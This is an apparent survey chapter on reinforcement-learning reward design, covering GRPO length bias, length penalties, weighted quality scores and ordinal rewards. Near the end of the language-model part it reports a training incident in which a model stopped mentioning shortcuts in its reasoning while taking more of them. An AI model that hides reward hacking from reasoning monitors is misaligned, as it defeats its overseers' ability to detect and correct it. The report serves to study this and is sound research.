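Most participants in the Hungry Thirsty study submitted overfitted rewards, and an automated search could easily do the same. Eureka trains every candidate reward with the same algorithm and settings and keeps the one with the highest score. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's success depends on the algorithm, and give this as one reason for showing GPT-4 how each reward term changes during training. That feedback helps GPT-4 adapt the reward to PPO, which could make overfitting worse.

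Luck adds to the problem, because Eureka trains only one agent per candidate reward during the search. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, with an average success rate of 50%, and individual runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of the 16 runs will then have a success rate of about 68% on average. This effect does not inflate the reported results, because Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward before reporting its score, but it can still lead the search to keep the wrong reward.

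Neither Ma and colleagues nor the 2026 comparison retrained the winning rewards with a different algorithm, so their results don't show how common such overfitting is. The most direct evidence comes from *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which a language model wrote additional rewards and descriptions of the state for agents that learned with an algorithm called TD3. The same additions also improved results with two other algorithms, PPO and SAC, though a search using PPO might have found better ones for PPO.

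Overfitting to a task is a related risk. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs that modify the learning process, then tested each program on tasks not used to evolve it. One program beat the baseline in six of eight cases. Another did so in only two, although later evolution had already replaced it. Fixed constants were one suspected cause, since a number that suits one task's reward scale may not suit another's.

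A search could guard against overfitting by scoring each candidate reward with several algorithms and keeping the reward with the best average. With three algorithms, a search of 40 candidates would need 120 training runs. The extra runs would be wasteful for someone who needs one trained robot and will never reuse the reward, but they make more sense for a reward that other researchers will use to compare algorithms.

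## Language models: length penalties and weighted quality scores

Language models can write rewards for robots, but developers also use rewards to train the models themselves. These rewards are often short formulas written by hand. The designer again has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed and how much to weight each kind of quality.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the question plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the trajectory is the whole answer. A checker scores the finished answer, for example by comparing a calculated result with the known solution or by running a program on test cases. For qualities that no program can check, developers use rewards learned from human comparisons.

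### Comparing answers to the same question

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works in four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, typically between four and sixteen.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
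4. The algorithm makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Developers still find the formula for the reward by trial and error. *RoboReason* (2026) describes training a model to put items in the right order. Its developers tried a reward of 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise, then a rank correlation, and settled on the share of pairs in the right order. If the model swaps two adjacent items in a list of five, the first formula gives 0 and the last gives 0.9.

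The third step cancels some of the designer's choices. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a weight w times a brevity score between 0 and 1. The table shows four answers under three versions of this reward, with the advantages in brackets:

| Answer | Brevity | w = 0.5 | w = 0.5, then times 10, minus 3 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 (0.63) | 7 (0.63) | 1 (−1) |
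| Correct | 0.5 | 1.25 (1.26) | 9.5 (1.26) | 2 (1) |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 (−1.26) | −0.5 (−1.26) | 1 (−1) |
| Wrong | 1 | 0.5 (−0.63) | 2 (−0.63) | 2 (1) |

Multiplying all rewards by 10 and subtracting 3 doesn't affect training, but changing the weight does. With w = 2, the algorithm discourages the long correct answer and encourages the shortest wrong one.

Dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the weight on the length term when every answer is correct. Suppose all four answers are correct and have brevity scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With a small weight of 0.01, the rewards are 1, 1.002, 1.004 and 1.006, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With a weight of 1, the advantages are exactly the same. Reducing the weight therefore doesn't reduce the pressure towards shorter answers on questions the model always gets right.

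If all answers to a question get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. This is the sparse-reward problem again, since the model gets no guidance from a question it never answers correctly.

### Why answers grow longer

Answers often lengthen during training, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a model with a trillion parameters, found that answers kept growing even for simple questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made answers nearly twice as long for little extra reward. According to *Ring-Zero*, answers grow because writing more is the safer way to earn the reward. If only correctness counts, another round of checking may catch a mistake and does not lower the reward.

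Part of the growth may come from the algorithm instead. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in the answer, which has the same effect as dividing its advantage by its length. With an advantage of −1, a wrong answer of 200 tokens counts as −0.005 per token and a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens as only −0.0005. The division therefore favors longer answers when the model is wrong, but shorter ones when it is right, because a short correct answer gets a larger boost per token.

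Many people took the increasingly long answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with GRPO, as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may account for some of the growth. They also found the same division by length in every popular open-source implementation of PPO they examined, including some older than GRPO, although the formula for PPO doesn't contain it.

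Their corrected version, called Dr. GRPO, omits the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. It stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer without reducing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 43.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, which was then a record for a model of its size. Without the division by the standard deviation, a small length term also stays small when all answers are correct.

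Two other papers report evidence for the bias. *R²PO* (2026) measured the length of answers to 100 school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. The change is small and based on few wrong answers, but it is in the predicted direction. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two versions of a simpler training method and found that outputs were longer when the model learned from wrong answers as well as correct ones.

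### Formulas for rewarding short answers

Removing the bias does not make a model concise, so many developers add a length term. Each token is a step, so the simplest such term is a step penalty. Three reports from 2025 use more elaborate versions:

- The Kimi Team, in *Kimi k1.5*, compare each answer with the shortest and longest in its group. A correct answer of n tokens gets an extra 0.5 − (n − shortest)/(longest − shortest), multiplied by a weight. The shortest correct answer can thus gain 0.5 and the longest can lose 0.5. Wrong answers can lose reward for length but never gain any.
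- Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *DAPO*, penalize only answers that come close to the length limit. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and then grows evenly until it reaches 1 at 20,480 tokens.
- Aggarwal and Welleck, in *L1*, state a target length in the question and subtract α for every token by which the answer misses it. If α is 0.0003, a correct answer that is more than 3,333 tokens off target scores less than a wrong answer of exactly the right length.

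The Kimi formula always puts the shortest and longest answers 1 point apart before weighting, whether they differ by 10 tokens or by 10,000. The L1 formula takes the size of the difference into account, but the designer has to choose the penalty per token.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared three more methods from 2025 under the same conditions. The first, RLOO-LP, gives wrong answers 0 and correct answers

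1 − α × S((n − m)/s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same question, and S is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. If α is 0.4 and correct answers average 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000, an answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.89 and one of 5,000 earns 0.71. As long as α is below 1, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

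The second method, ALP, charges more per token on easy questions. Its reward is

c − β × n × max(a, 1/G),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a is the share of correct answers in the group, and G is the size of the group. Suppose β is 0.0001 and G is 8. If seven of the eight answers are correct, 1,000 tokens cost 0.0875, but if only one is correct, they cost 0.0125.

ALP subtracts the penalty from wrong answers too, so a short wrong answer can outscore a long correct one. In the easier of the two groups, a correct answer of 13,000 tokens scores −0.14, while a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens scores −0.09. Whether this reversal can happen depends on both the size of the penalty and the length limit, as with the parcel robot's length bonus. At the same β, it could not happen with a limit of 11,000 tokens.

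The third method, DRPO, compares the lengths of correct answers only with one another. Under RLOO-LP, a long correct answer can have a negative advantage if the rest of the group is correct and shorter, so training discourages it. DRPO gives shorter correct answers more weight but never gives a correct answer a negative signal.

### How much length is best?

Nohara and colleagues trained three small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, and one of them also on programming. They varied the strength of each penalty and plotted accuracy against average answer length. In many cases, accuracy rose with length, then levelled off or fell.

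The clearest gain was for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on AIME 2024. Compared with no length penalty, the best setting of ALP cut its average answer from over 12,000 tokens to about 6,600 and raised its accuracy from 19.5% to 24.7%. Since AIME has only 30 problems and this was the best of several settings, the true gain may be smaller. Qwen3-1.7B gained no accuracy from a penalty, doing as well or slightly better without one than with the best setting of ALP.

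Nohara and colleagues also found that the most common answer among many attempts at the same question was correct more often as the attempts got longer, even where single attempts got worse. For example, suppose a model that makes short attempts gets 60% of questions right every time and the rest wrong every time. With longer attempts, the right answer might be the most common one for 70% of questions but appear in only 80% of the attempts at them. If all other attempts are wrong, accuracy falls from 60% to 56% for single attempts but rises from 60% to 70% for the most common answer.

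The best penalty strength therefore depends on how people will use the model. Someone who needs one answer may want a stronger penalty than someone who can run ten attempts and take a vote. The best strength also varied between methods and models, and Nohara and colleagues say finding it still takes a manual search.

### More weight on syntax, worse syntax

Length is only one quality that a formula can measure. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn descriptions of business processes, such as handling an order, into flow diagrams. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 in three respects:

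- syntax, the average over 16 rules, such as that every branching point needs a matching point where the branches rejoin
- readability, based on 15 measures of complexity, most of which favour small and simple diagrams
- faithfulness, based on seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

The reward was a weighted average of the three scores, or −1 if the output wasn't a valid diagram. One version weighted the scores equally, and three others gave one score 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. Rombach and colleagues trained two models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. Both had first learned to imitate example diagrams. The scores below are averages over the valid diagrams among 105 test cases:

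| Model and reward | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama, 60% syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama, 60% readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama, 60% faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
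| Qwen, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen, 60% syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen, 60% readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen, 60% faithfulness | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

Giving syntax 60% of the weight lowered Llama's syntax score to 0.662, from 0.926 with equal weights, leaving it below its score before training. Each of the other two uneven rewards also produced a lower score on the quality it emphasized than equal weights did. Qwen was more stable. Extra weight on readability improved readability at the expense of syntax, and extra weight on syntax made almost no difference. But extra weight on faithfulness reduced faithfulness and raised readability. Rombach and colleagues suggest that simplifying diagrams is the easiest way for a model to increase its reward, whatever the weights.

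Under the syntax-weighted reward, Llama's valid diagrams score 0.68 on average after training with that reward and 0.86 after training with equal weights. Bad syntax was therefore not optimal under this reward, and training with it had got stuck at a suboptimal policy. That training still raised the total reward, because the number of valid diagrams rose from 36 to 82 and each invalid diagram incurs a 1-point penalty.

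Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the heavy weight makes the comparison within each group of four answers depend mostly on syntax, in which the answers may hardly differ, so the advantages are mostly noise. Second, all three scores depend on the structure of the same diagram, so optimizing one disrupts the structure the others depend on.

The first explanation works only if the answers have small, accidental differences in syntax. If four valid answers had exactly the same syntax score, weights of 60%, 20% and 20% would give the same advantages as equal weights, because the other two scores would still count equally and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the change of scale. Rombach and colleagues tested neither explanation.

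Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because they trained each version only once. As a check, they trained with two separately written programs that compute the same equal-weight reward. Llama's syntax score was 0.926 with one and 0.869 with the other. When they skipped the stage of imitating examples, the two scores were 0.664 and 0.839. The run that scored 0.664 also had nearly the same readability and faithfulness as the syntax-weighted run in the table, so Llama can end up with similar scores even with equal weights. The drop of 0.264 is larger than either gap between identical rewards, but they would need repeated runs to tell how much of it the weights caused.

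Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as a default, and their results support this for models first trained to imitate examples. But the study's best syntax score, 0.928, came from Qwen trained without that stage and with 60% of the weight on faithfulness.

### A penalty with an unexpected job

Rombach and colleagues also tried scoring invalid diagrams 0 instead of −1, with equal weights. Qwen then produced almost the same simple structure for every description. Readability rose to 0.964, but syntax fell from 0.888 to 0.750 and faithfulness fell slightly. The number of valid diagrams rose from 101 to 104, even without the penalty for invalid ones.

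They suggest that the penalty preserves variety, because different descriptions need different structures to yield a valid diagram. This is hard to square with the 104 valid diagrams that came from a single template. Group comparison suggests another possibility. Take a group with three valid diagrams that score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, and one invalid diagram:

| Score for the invalid diagram | Advantage at 0.8 | Advantage at 0.9 | Advantage of the invalid diagram |
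|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.53 | 0.66 | −1.73 |
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.76 | −1.72 |

The penalty mainly shrinks the gap between the valid diagrams, from 0.28 to 0.13, and hardly changes how strongly training discourages the invalid one. Without the penalty, small gains in readability may therefore have influenced training more. This would also need testing, and it doesn't explain why the penalty made no significant difference to Llama. Rombach and colleagues attribute that to Llama rarely producing invalid diagrams to begin with, but before reinforcement learning only 36 of its 105 outputs were valid, compared with 78 of Qwen's.

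### Partial credit for slow programs

In programming tasks, a simple program may be correct but too slow for large inputs, while a faster one is harder to get right. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models with six rewards that differ in strictness. The loosest gives 1 if a program passes all tests with inputs of fewer than 100 characters. Each of the next four raises this limit tenfold, and the strictest requires the program to pass every test.

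They then judged all the models on the full set of tests. On hard problems, models trained with looser rewards failed more often by running out of time or memory, and models trained with stricter rewards failed more often by giving wrong results. The share of problems solved stayed nearly the same.

Two of their examples show how the models differed. In one problem, where horizontal bars fall down a grid, both models began with an efficient method that gave wrong results. The loosely trained model then switched to a step-by-step simulation and solved the problem in all five attempts, while the strictly trained one kept repairing the efficient method and never solved it. In the other problem, finding a very large palindrome, both started with a slow search. The strictly trained model switched to a faster method and succeeded once in five attempts, while the loosely trained one ran out of time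 in all five.

Zheng and colleagues tried partial credit, giving a program a reward of 1/6 for passing the smallest tests, 2/6 for also passing the next size, and so on up to 1 for passing everything. The model ended up with the same trade-off as before and solved no more problems. A smoother version of the formula did slightly worse.

The partial-credit formula is the average of the six original rewards. Suppose a model can either write a slow program that is sure to pass the tests at all but the three largest sizes, or attempt a fast program that passes every test with probability p and otherwise fails even the smallest. Under partial credit the slow program earns 3/6, so the fast one is worth attempting when p is above 50%. Under the strictest reward the fast program is the better choice at any p above 0, while under the loosest the slow one is always better. Partial credit therefore puts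 the threshold for attempting the fast program between these two, but it doesn't make the model better at writing fast programs.

Zheng and colleagues explain the result by noting that partial credit uses the same test results and gives the model no information about why a program failed. They also trained the model to repair its failed programs, showing it each one with a summary of the test results. With this training, the larger model solved 62.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 61.2% when it was given extra attempts instead. There was practically no gain on hard problems, and they treat the results as exploratory.

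Another of their methods lets a developer choose the balance after training. They averaged the parameters of a loosely trained and a strictly trained model, and the resulting models fell along the same trade-off. Moving the parameters further in the same direction, past those of the strictly trained model, reduced time and memory failures further but made wrong results more common. On problems that both this model and the strictly trained one solved, its programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average.

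### A hint about order in Sudoku

Extra terms can also help. Gupta and Gupta (2025), in *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training*, trained a small language model to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out one cell at a time. A model that first learned from solutions with the cells in random order got 28.2% of the cells right, while one that learned from solutions in the order used by a Sudoku-solving program got 52.0%.

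They then used GRPO to train the first model further with a mix of two rewards. One was the share of cells filled correctly, which gave credit for incomplete solutions. The other gave each correct cell 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between its position in the model's sequence and its position in the program's. A correct cell in the right position scores 1, and one that comes four places early or late scores 0.2.

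| Weight on correct cells | Weight on order | Cells correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 43.8% |
| 75% | 25% | 49.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 46.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 37.8% |
| 0% | 100% | 26.2% |

The model did best with a quarter of the weight on order, which brought it close to the model that had learned from ordered solutions. With all the weight on order, it did slightly worse than before the extra training. The study covers one task and one small model and reports a single result per mixture, so the exact best mixture is uncertain.

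The two rewards had very different sizes, so Gupta and Gupta divided each by its average before training. With a weight of 25%, the order reward then supplies a quarter of the total reward at the start of training. But GRPO responds to differences between answers, not to averages. If the cell reward varies by 10% of its average within a group and the order reward by 30%, weights of 75% and 25% give them equal influence, since 0.75 × 10% equals 0.25 × 30%. To control each reward's influence, a designer would have to divide it by its typical spread within a group rather than by its average.

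### When the score improves but the work does not

A weighted score can mislead even when no model is trained on it. In *GRACE-DS*, Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) tested language models that build statistical models from tables of data. Their score gives 55% of the weight to predictive performance, 15% to planning and 30% to the quality of the code and process, with deductions for faults. In two experiments, they instructed the language models to maximize this score. It rose by only 0.003 and 0.014, while quality on hidden test data fell by 0.050 and 0.039.

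Training can have a stronger effect, especially if the reward depends on what a model writes about its own work. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model took a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

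Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it, and the reward is the same for both. A larger penalty would strengthen the incentive for both. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

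## CartPole, Acrobot and the 8-puzzle: learning from order without magnitude

Fürnkranz and colleagues use chess annotations as an example of feedback that ranks options without saying how far apart they are. Commentators rate moves with six symbols, from worst to best: "??" (a blunder), "?", "?!", "!?", "!" and "!!" (an excellent move). Other symbols rate positions, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. A move marked "!" is better than one marked "?", but nobody has defined how much it adds to the chance of winning. The two scales are not interchangeable, since the only move that avoids immediate defeat may deserve "!!" and still leave a bad position.

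The methods described so far would require a designer to replace such symbols with numbers and make up the distances between them. Several algorithms avoid this by using only the order of the symbols.

### When the order does not settle the choice

*Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) described tasks in which each step yields a level on an ordered scale instead of a number. A small example shows why the distances between levels can matter. In state 1, the agent can stay for a small reward or gamble for a big one. Half the time, the gamble takes it to state 2, where it spends one step without reward before returning. With γ = 0.5, always staying is worth 2 times the small reward, and always gambling is worth 1.6 times the big one.

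| Big reward | Small reward | No reward | Value of gambling | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 16 | 18 |

The rewards have the same order in both rows, but the best policy differs. Gambling is better only if the big reward is more than 1.25 times the small one, and the order alone doesn't determine whether it is.

An agent that knows only the order therefore needs another way to compare policies. Weng summarizes each trajectory by how often each reward level occurs in it, counting later rewards less if there is discounting. If the agent preferred the trajectory with more rewards of the highest level, and looked at the second level only to break ties, a single top reward would outweigh a hundred rewards of the next level.

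Another idea is to draw one reward at random from each policy and prefer the policy that more often has the better draw. This can go in circles, as in an example that Weng adapted from earlier work. Each policy yields 100 rewards, and level 1 is the best:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
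| C | 49 | 0 | 0 | 51 | 0 |

A beats B in 51% of draws, B beats C in 51%, and C beats A in 74%.

Weng's solution is to compare every policy with the same reference point, such as a path that the designer considers acceptable. Suppose a robot crosses dangerous ground, and 40% of the steps on the reference path are safe, 30% mildly dangerous, 20% dangerous and 10% very dangerous. The reward for each level is the share of reference steps that are no better than it, which gives 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Comparisons can no longer go in circles, because these are ordinary numerical rewards. The designer chooses an example path instead of four numbers, but a different path would give different numbers. In a 2012 follow-up, *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes*, Weng acknowledges that the method moves the difficulty to choosing a reference point, and proposes comparing policies by their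 median reward instead, which needs no reference point and ignores extreme outcomes.

### Ordinal Q-learning

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Q-learning to ordinal rewards by comparing the available actions with one another. In place of a single estimated return for each action in each state, their version stores a list D, with one entry for each reward level, which estimates how often that level will occur from now on. After each step, it updates the list for the chosen action:

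D ← D + α[e + γD′ − D].

Here α is the learning rate, e is a list with a 1 for the level just received and 0 for all others, and D′ is the list for the best action in the next state.

To choose an action, the algorithm divides each list by its total, so that the entries become probabilities. It then calculates how likely action a is to yield a better level than action b, counting a tie as half a win:

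P(a beats b) = sum over all levels i of pᵢ(a) × [probability that b yields a level worse than i + ½pᵢ(b)].

The algorithm scores each action by its average probability of beating each of the other actions, and picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose a steady action always leads to a fair outcome, while a risky one leads to a good outcome 40% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. The steady action gives the better outcome with probability 0.6, so ordinal Q-learning picks it. If bad, fair and good outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, the expected reward is 1 for the steady action and 4 for the risky one, so ordinary Q-learning picks the risky one. If they are instead worth 0, 5 and 10, the expected rewards are 5 and 4, and both algorithms pick the steady action.

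Averaging over the other actions always produces a ranking, even when the comparisons are cyclic, but the ranking can depend on which actions are available. If Weng's three policies were three actions, C would have the highest score, 61.5%, followed by B with 50% and A with 38.5%. If A became unavailable, B would rank above C, because it beats C in 51% of draws. Removing the worst action would reverse the order of the other two, which cannot happen when each action has a fixed expected return.

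Dividing by the total also discards the number of rewards. If one action leads to a single good reward before the run ends and another leads to ten, both are "100% good" and the actions tie. Weng could use shares of good rewards because all trajectories in that framework have the same length. When runs differ in length, these shares may not reflect what the designer wants.

### CartPole and Acrobot

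Zap and colleagues tested their algorithm on two standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. In Acrobot, it swings a two-part arm hanging from a fixed point, with a motor only in the middle joint, until the free end reaches a given height. They trained agents with the usual rewards, with only the order of those rewards, and with altered rewards meant to simulate a task for which nobody had carefully engineered the numbers. To alter the rewards, they subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the result by 100.

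In CartPole, ordinal Q-learning reached the top score of 200 sooner than ordinary Q-learning with the usual rewards, and did much better than ordinary Q-learning with the altered rewards. In tests of deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, the ordinal agents and those with the usual rewards scored close to 150 after 160 episodes, while those with the altered rewards stayed below 100. After 1,000 episodes, all three did about equally well.

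The difference was larger in Acrobot. After 1,000 episodes of deep Q-learning, the ordinal agents and those with the usual rewards reached the goal almost every time, but agents with the altered rewards reached it only about 60% of the time. Early in training, agents with the usual rewards did better than the ordinal agents. The figures are averages over five training runs, so 60% could mean that three runs succeeded and two failed completely.

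The ordinal agents also took longer to train on Acrobot, about 13.3 hours for 1,000 episodes compared with 6.5. Their algorithm uses a separate network for each action.

### What the altered rewards changed

According to the Farama Foundation's *Acrobot* documentation, the usual reward is −1 for every step that does not reach the goal and 0 for the step that does. The alteration changes these to 0 and 0.01, which removes the step penalty and adds a small reward at the goal, so it does more than rescale the reward.

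With the discount factor of 0.9 that Zap and colleagues used, this does not change the best policy. As in the section on reaching a goal, a discounted step penalty and a discounted goal reward rank all policies the same way, apart from a negligible effect of the 500-step time limit. The usual return is 1,000 times the altered return, minus 10.

The lower success rate must therefore come from how the agents learned. One likely reason is that they explored less, since initial estimates near 0 are optimistic with a step penalty but not with the altered rewards. Another possible reason is that the difference between reaching the goal in 50 steps and never reaching it is about 0.057 with the usual rewards but only 0.000057 with the altered ones, which a neural network's random errors could easily hide. Zap and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

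Neither change affected the ordinal agents because the order of the rewards stayed the same. This is an advantage, but the experiment doesn't show that specifying only the order of rewards protects a designer from choosing bad distances between them. Acrobot has only two reward values, so there is only one distance, and changing its size cannot create a wrong trade-off like the one in Weng's gambling example. Testing this would require at least three reward values.

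In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, the reward is +1 for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. If +1 were the only reward, every action would tie in ordinal Q-learning, and the altered reward would always be 0. Agents learned the task in both versions, so the experiment must have used at least one other value, perhaps a lower reward for dropping the pole, but Zap and colleagues do not list it.

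### Tree search on the 8-puzzle

An agent with a simulator can also compare possible futures before it acts. Monte Carlo tree search does this by simulating many continuations from the current position and building a tree of the positions it visits. It returns more often to moves with good average results, but adds a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. The designer has to tune the size of this bonus.

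Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced the averages with comparisons. At each position, their algorithm picks two moves, simulates both and records which simulation ended better. They tested it on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid into a target arrangement. When a simulation stopped before solving the puzzle, they scored it by estimating the number of moves still needed. The estimate is the sum of the tiles' distances from their target squares, plus 2 for each pair of tiles that are in the right row or column but have to pass each other. The numerical version of the search received this estimate, while the preference-based version received only the information about which of two results was better.

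Joppen and colleagues varied the size of the exploration bonus and the length of the simulations, and played 100 games for each combination of settings and search budget. At the best settings, the two versions had similar win rates. The numerical version did somewhat better with budgets of up to 1,000 simulated moves per decision, and the preference-based version usually did slightly better with larger ones.

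The versions differed more when the settings were not ideal. Outside the best 20% of settings, the numerical version's win rate fell sharply, while the preference-based version still did almost as well there as with its best settings. With large budgets, however, the preference-based version improved more slowly unless it had good settings.

The preference-based search may be robust partly because of the scale of its results. It adds its bonus to a share of wins, which is always between 0 and 1. In the numerical search, a bonus that suits rewards between 0 and 1 will be too small for rewards between 0 and 100. But scale may not fully explain the robustness, because rescaling the numerical results at each position made little difference in a later experiment with video games.

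The comparisons take a lot of computation. For a position with ten possible moves, ten simulations give the numerical search a first estimate of every move, while covering every pair takes 45 comparisons. The preference-based search also has to follow two moves from every position it reaches, so a path through 10 positions becomes a tree with up to 1,023 positions and 512 simulated futures.

### Reusing earlier results

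*Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) avoids this growth by storing the results of earlier simulations. A new result can be compared with all the stored results for the other moves, so the algorithm follows only one path at a time. It rates moves by the same score as ordinal Q-learning, the average probability of beating another move. Updating this score takes 3 to 20 times as long as updating an average, but in many tasks the simulations take most of the time.

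Ordinal search is meant to avoid a particular weakness of numerical search. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually leads to progress but sometimes to death. A few deaths can pull the average for jumping below that for standing still, so an agent using numerical search never moves. An agent using ordinal search jumps if jumping turns out better than standing still more than half the time.

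Joppen and Fürnkranz tested several algorithms on seven video games, each with four search budgets. They tried 36 settings per algorithm and played 40 games with each. The ordinal search had the best average rank, 1.9, compared with 3.1 for the standard numerical search and 4.3 for the preference-based search. The table shows the win rate at the best settings for some of the games, with the average score in brackets:

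| Game and budget | Ordinal | Numerical | Preference-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whackamole, 10,000 | 100% (72.5) | 100% (44.4) | 97.5% (60.1) |
| Chase, 10,000 | 87.5% (6.2) | 80% (6.0) | 67.5% (5.2) |
| Boulderchase, 10,000 | 62.5% (23.7) | 75% (22.1) | 82.5% (27.3) |
| Zelda, 1,000 | 80% (8.8) | 85% (7.5) | 57.5% (8.6) |

In games that were easy to win, the ordinal search's main advantage was a higher score. The numerical search relied on one particular conversion of results into rewards. Lost games received between 0 and 1/3, unfinished games between 1/3 and 2/3, and won games between 2/3 and 1, with the score determining the exact value. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that another conversion would probably improve the numerical search's results. The ordinal search therefore beat reasonable but untuned rewards, which are what many designers have.

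### Ranking signals instead of weighting them

So far, the order has applied to outcomes. In HERON, the method introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024), the designer ranks the terms of the reward by importance instead of giving each a weight. To control traffic lights, for example, the designer might put the number of cars that get through first, the length of the queues second and the waiting time third.

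A program then compares pairs of trajectories. If they differ on the most important measurement by more than a set margin, the program prefers the better one. If not, it moves on to the next measurement, and it discards the pair if they don't differ by enough on any measurement. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and an ordinary algorithm trains the agent with the model's rewards.

Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on a simulated network with four sets of traffic lights. They judged the agents by a weighted sum of six measurements from earlier research. Agents trained with HERON scored higher on this sum than agents trained directly on it, and higher than agents trained on a sum whose weights shrink by a constant factor from one measurement to the next. The HERON agents also did better when the cars' speed changed halfway through training. Rescaling a measurement changes how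 much it influences a weighted sum, but not which of two trajectories is better on that measurement.

The gains elsewhere were uneven:

| Task and measure | Numbers set by hand | HERON |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems solved in one attempt | 1.71% | 1.72% |
| Programming problems solved in 50 attempts | 9.81% | 10.19% |
| Language model answers preferred to those of the starting model | 57.1% | 64.6% |
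| Simulated four-legged robot (Ant), normalized score | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Simulated running robot (Half-Cheetah), normalized score | 0.61 | 0.62 |

For the language model, HERON and the weighted rewards used different training algorithms, so the ranking may not explain the whole difference. On Half-Cheetah, the simulator's own reward scored 0.94, far above both alternatives. The robot tasks had no clear order of importance.

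HERON reduces the need for tuning more clearly than it improves results. In the traffic task, an automatic search for weights also produced good agents, but it needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs as HERON. Training with HERON took about 25% longer than training with fixed weights.

The method used by Bukharin and colleagues still depends on some numbers. They set each margin to one standard deviation of the measurement. With a margin of 0, the first measurement would determine the order of every pair not exactly tied on it. A larger margin gives the other measurements more influence, so the margins partly serve as weights. For the programming task, they also multiplied the learned reward by α³ for a program that passes all tests, α² for one that fails a test and α for one that causes an error, and tuned α over 1, 2 and 3.

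The margins can also make comparisons go in circles. Suppose the margins are 10 cars and 5 seconds:

| Trajectory | Cars that get through | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 20 seconds |
| Y | 108 | 30 seconds |
| Z | 116 | 40 seconds |

X beats Y and Y beats Z because in each pair the car counts are within the margin and the winner has shorter waits. But Z beats X because it lets 16 more cars through. No reward model can assign three numbers that agree with all three results, so fitting one determines a trade-off between cars and waiting time that the designer never stated.

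### What an order cannot express

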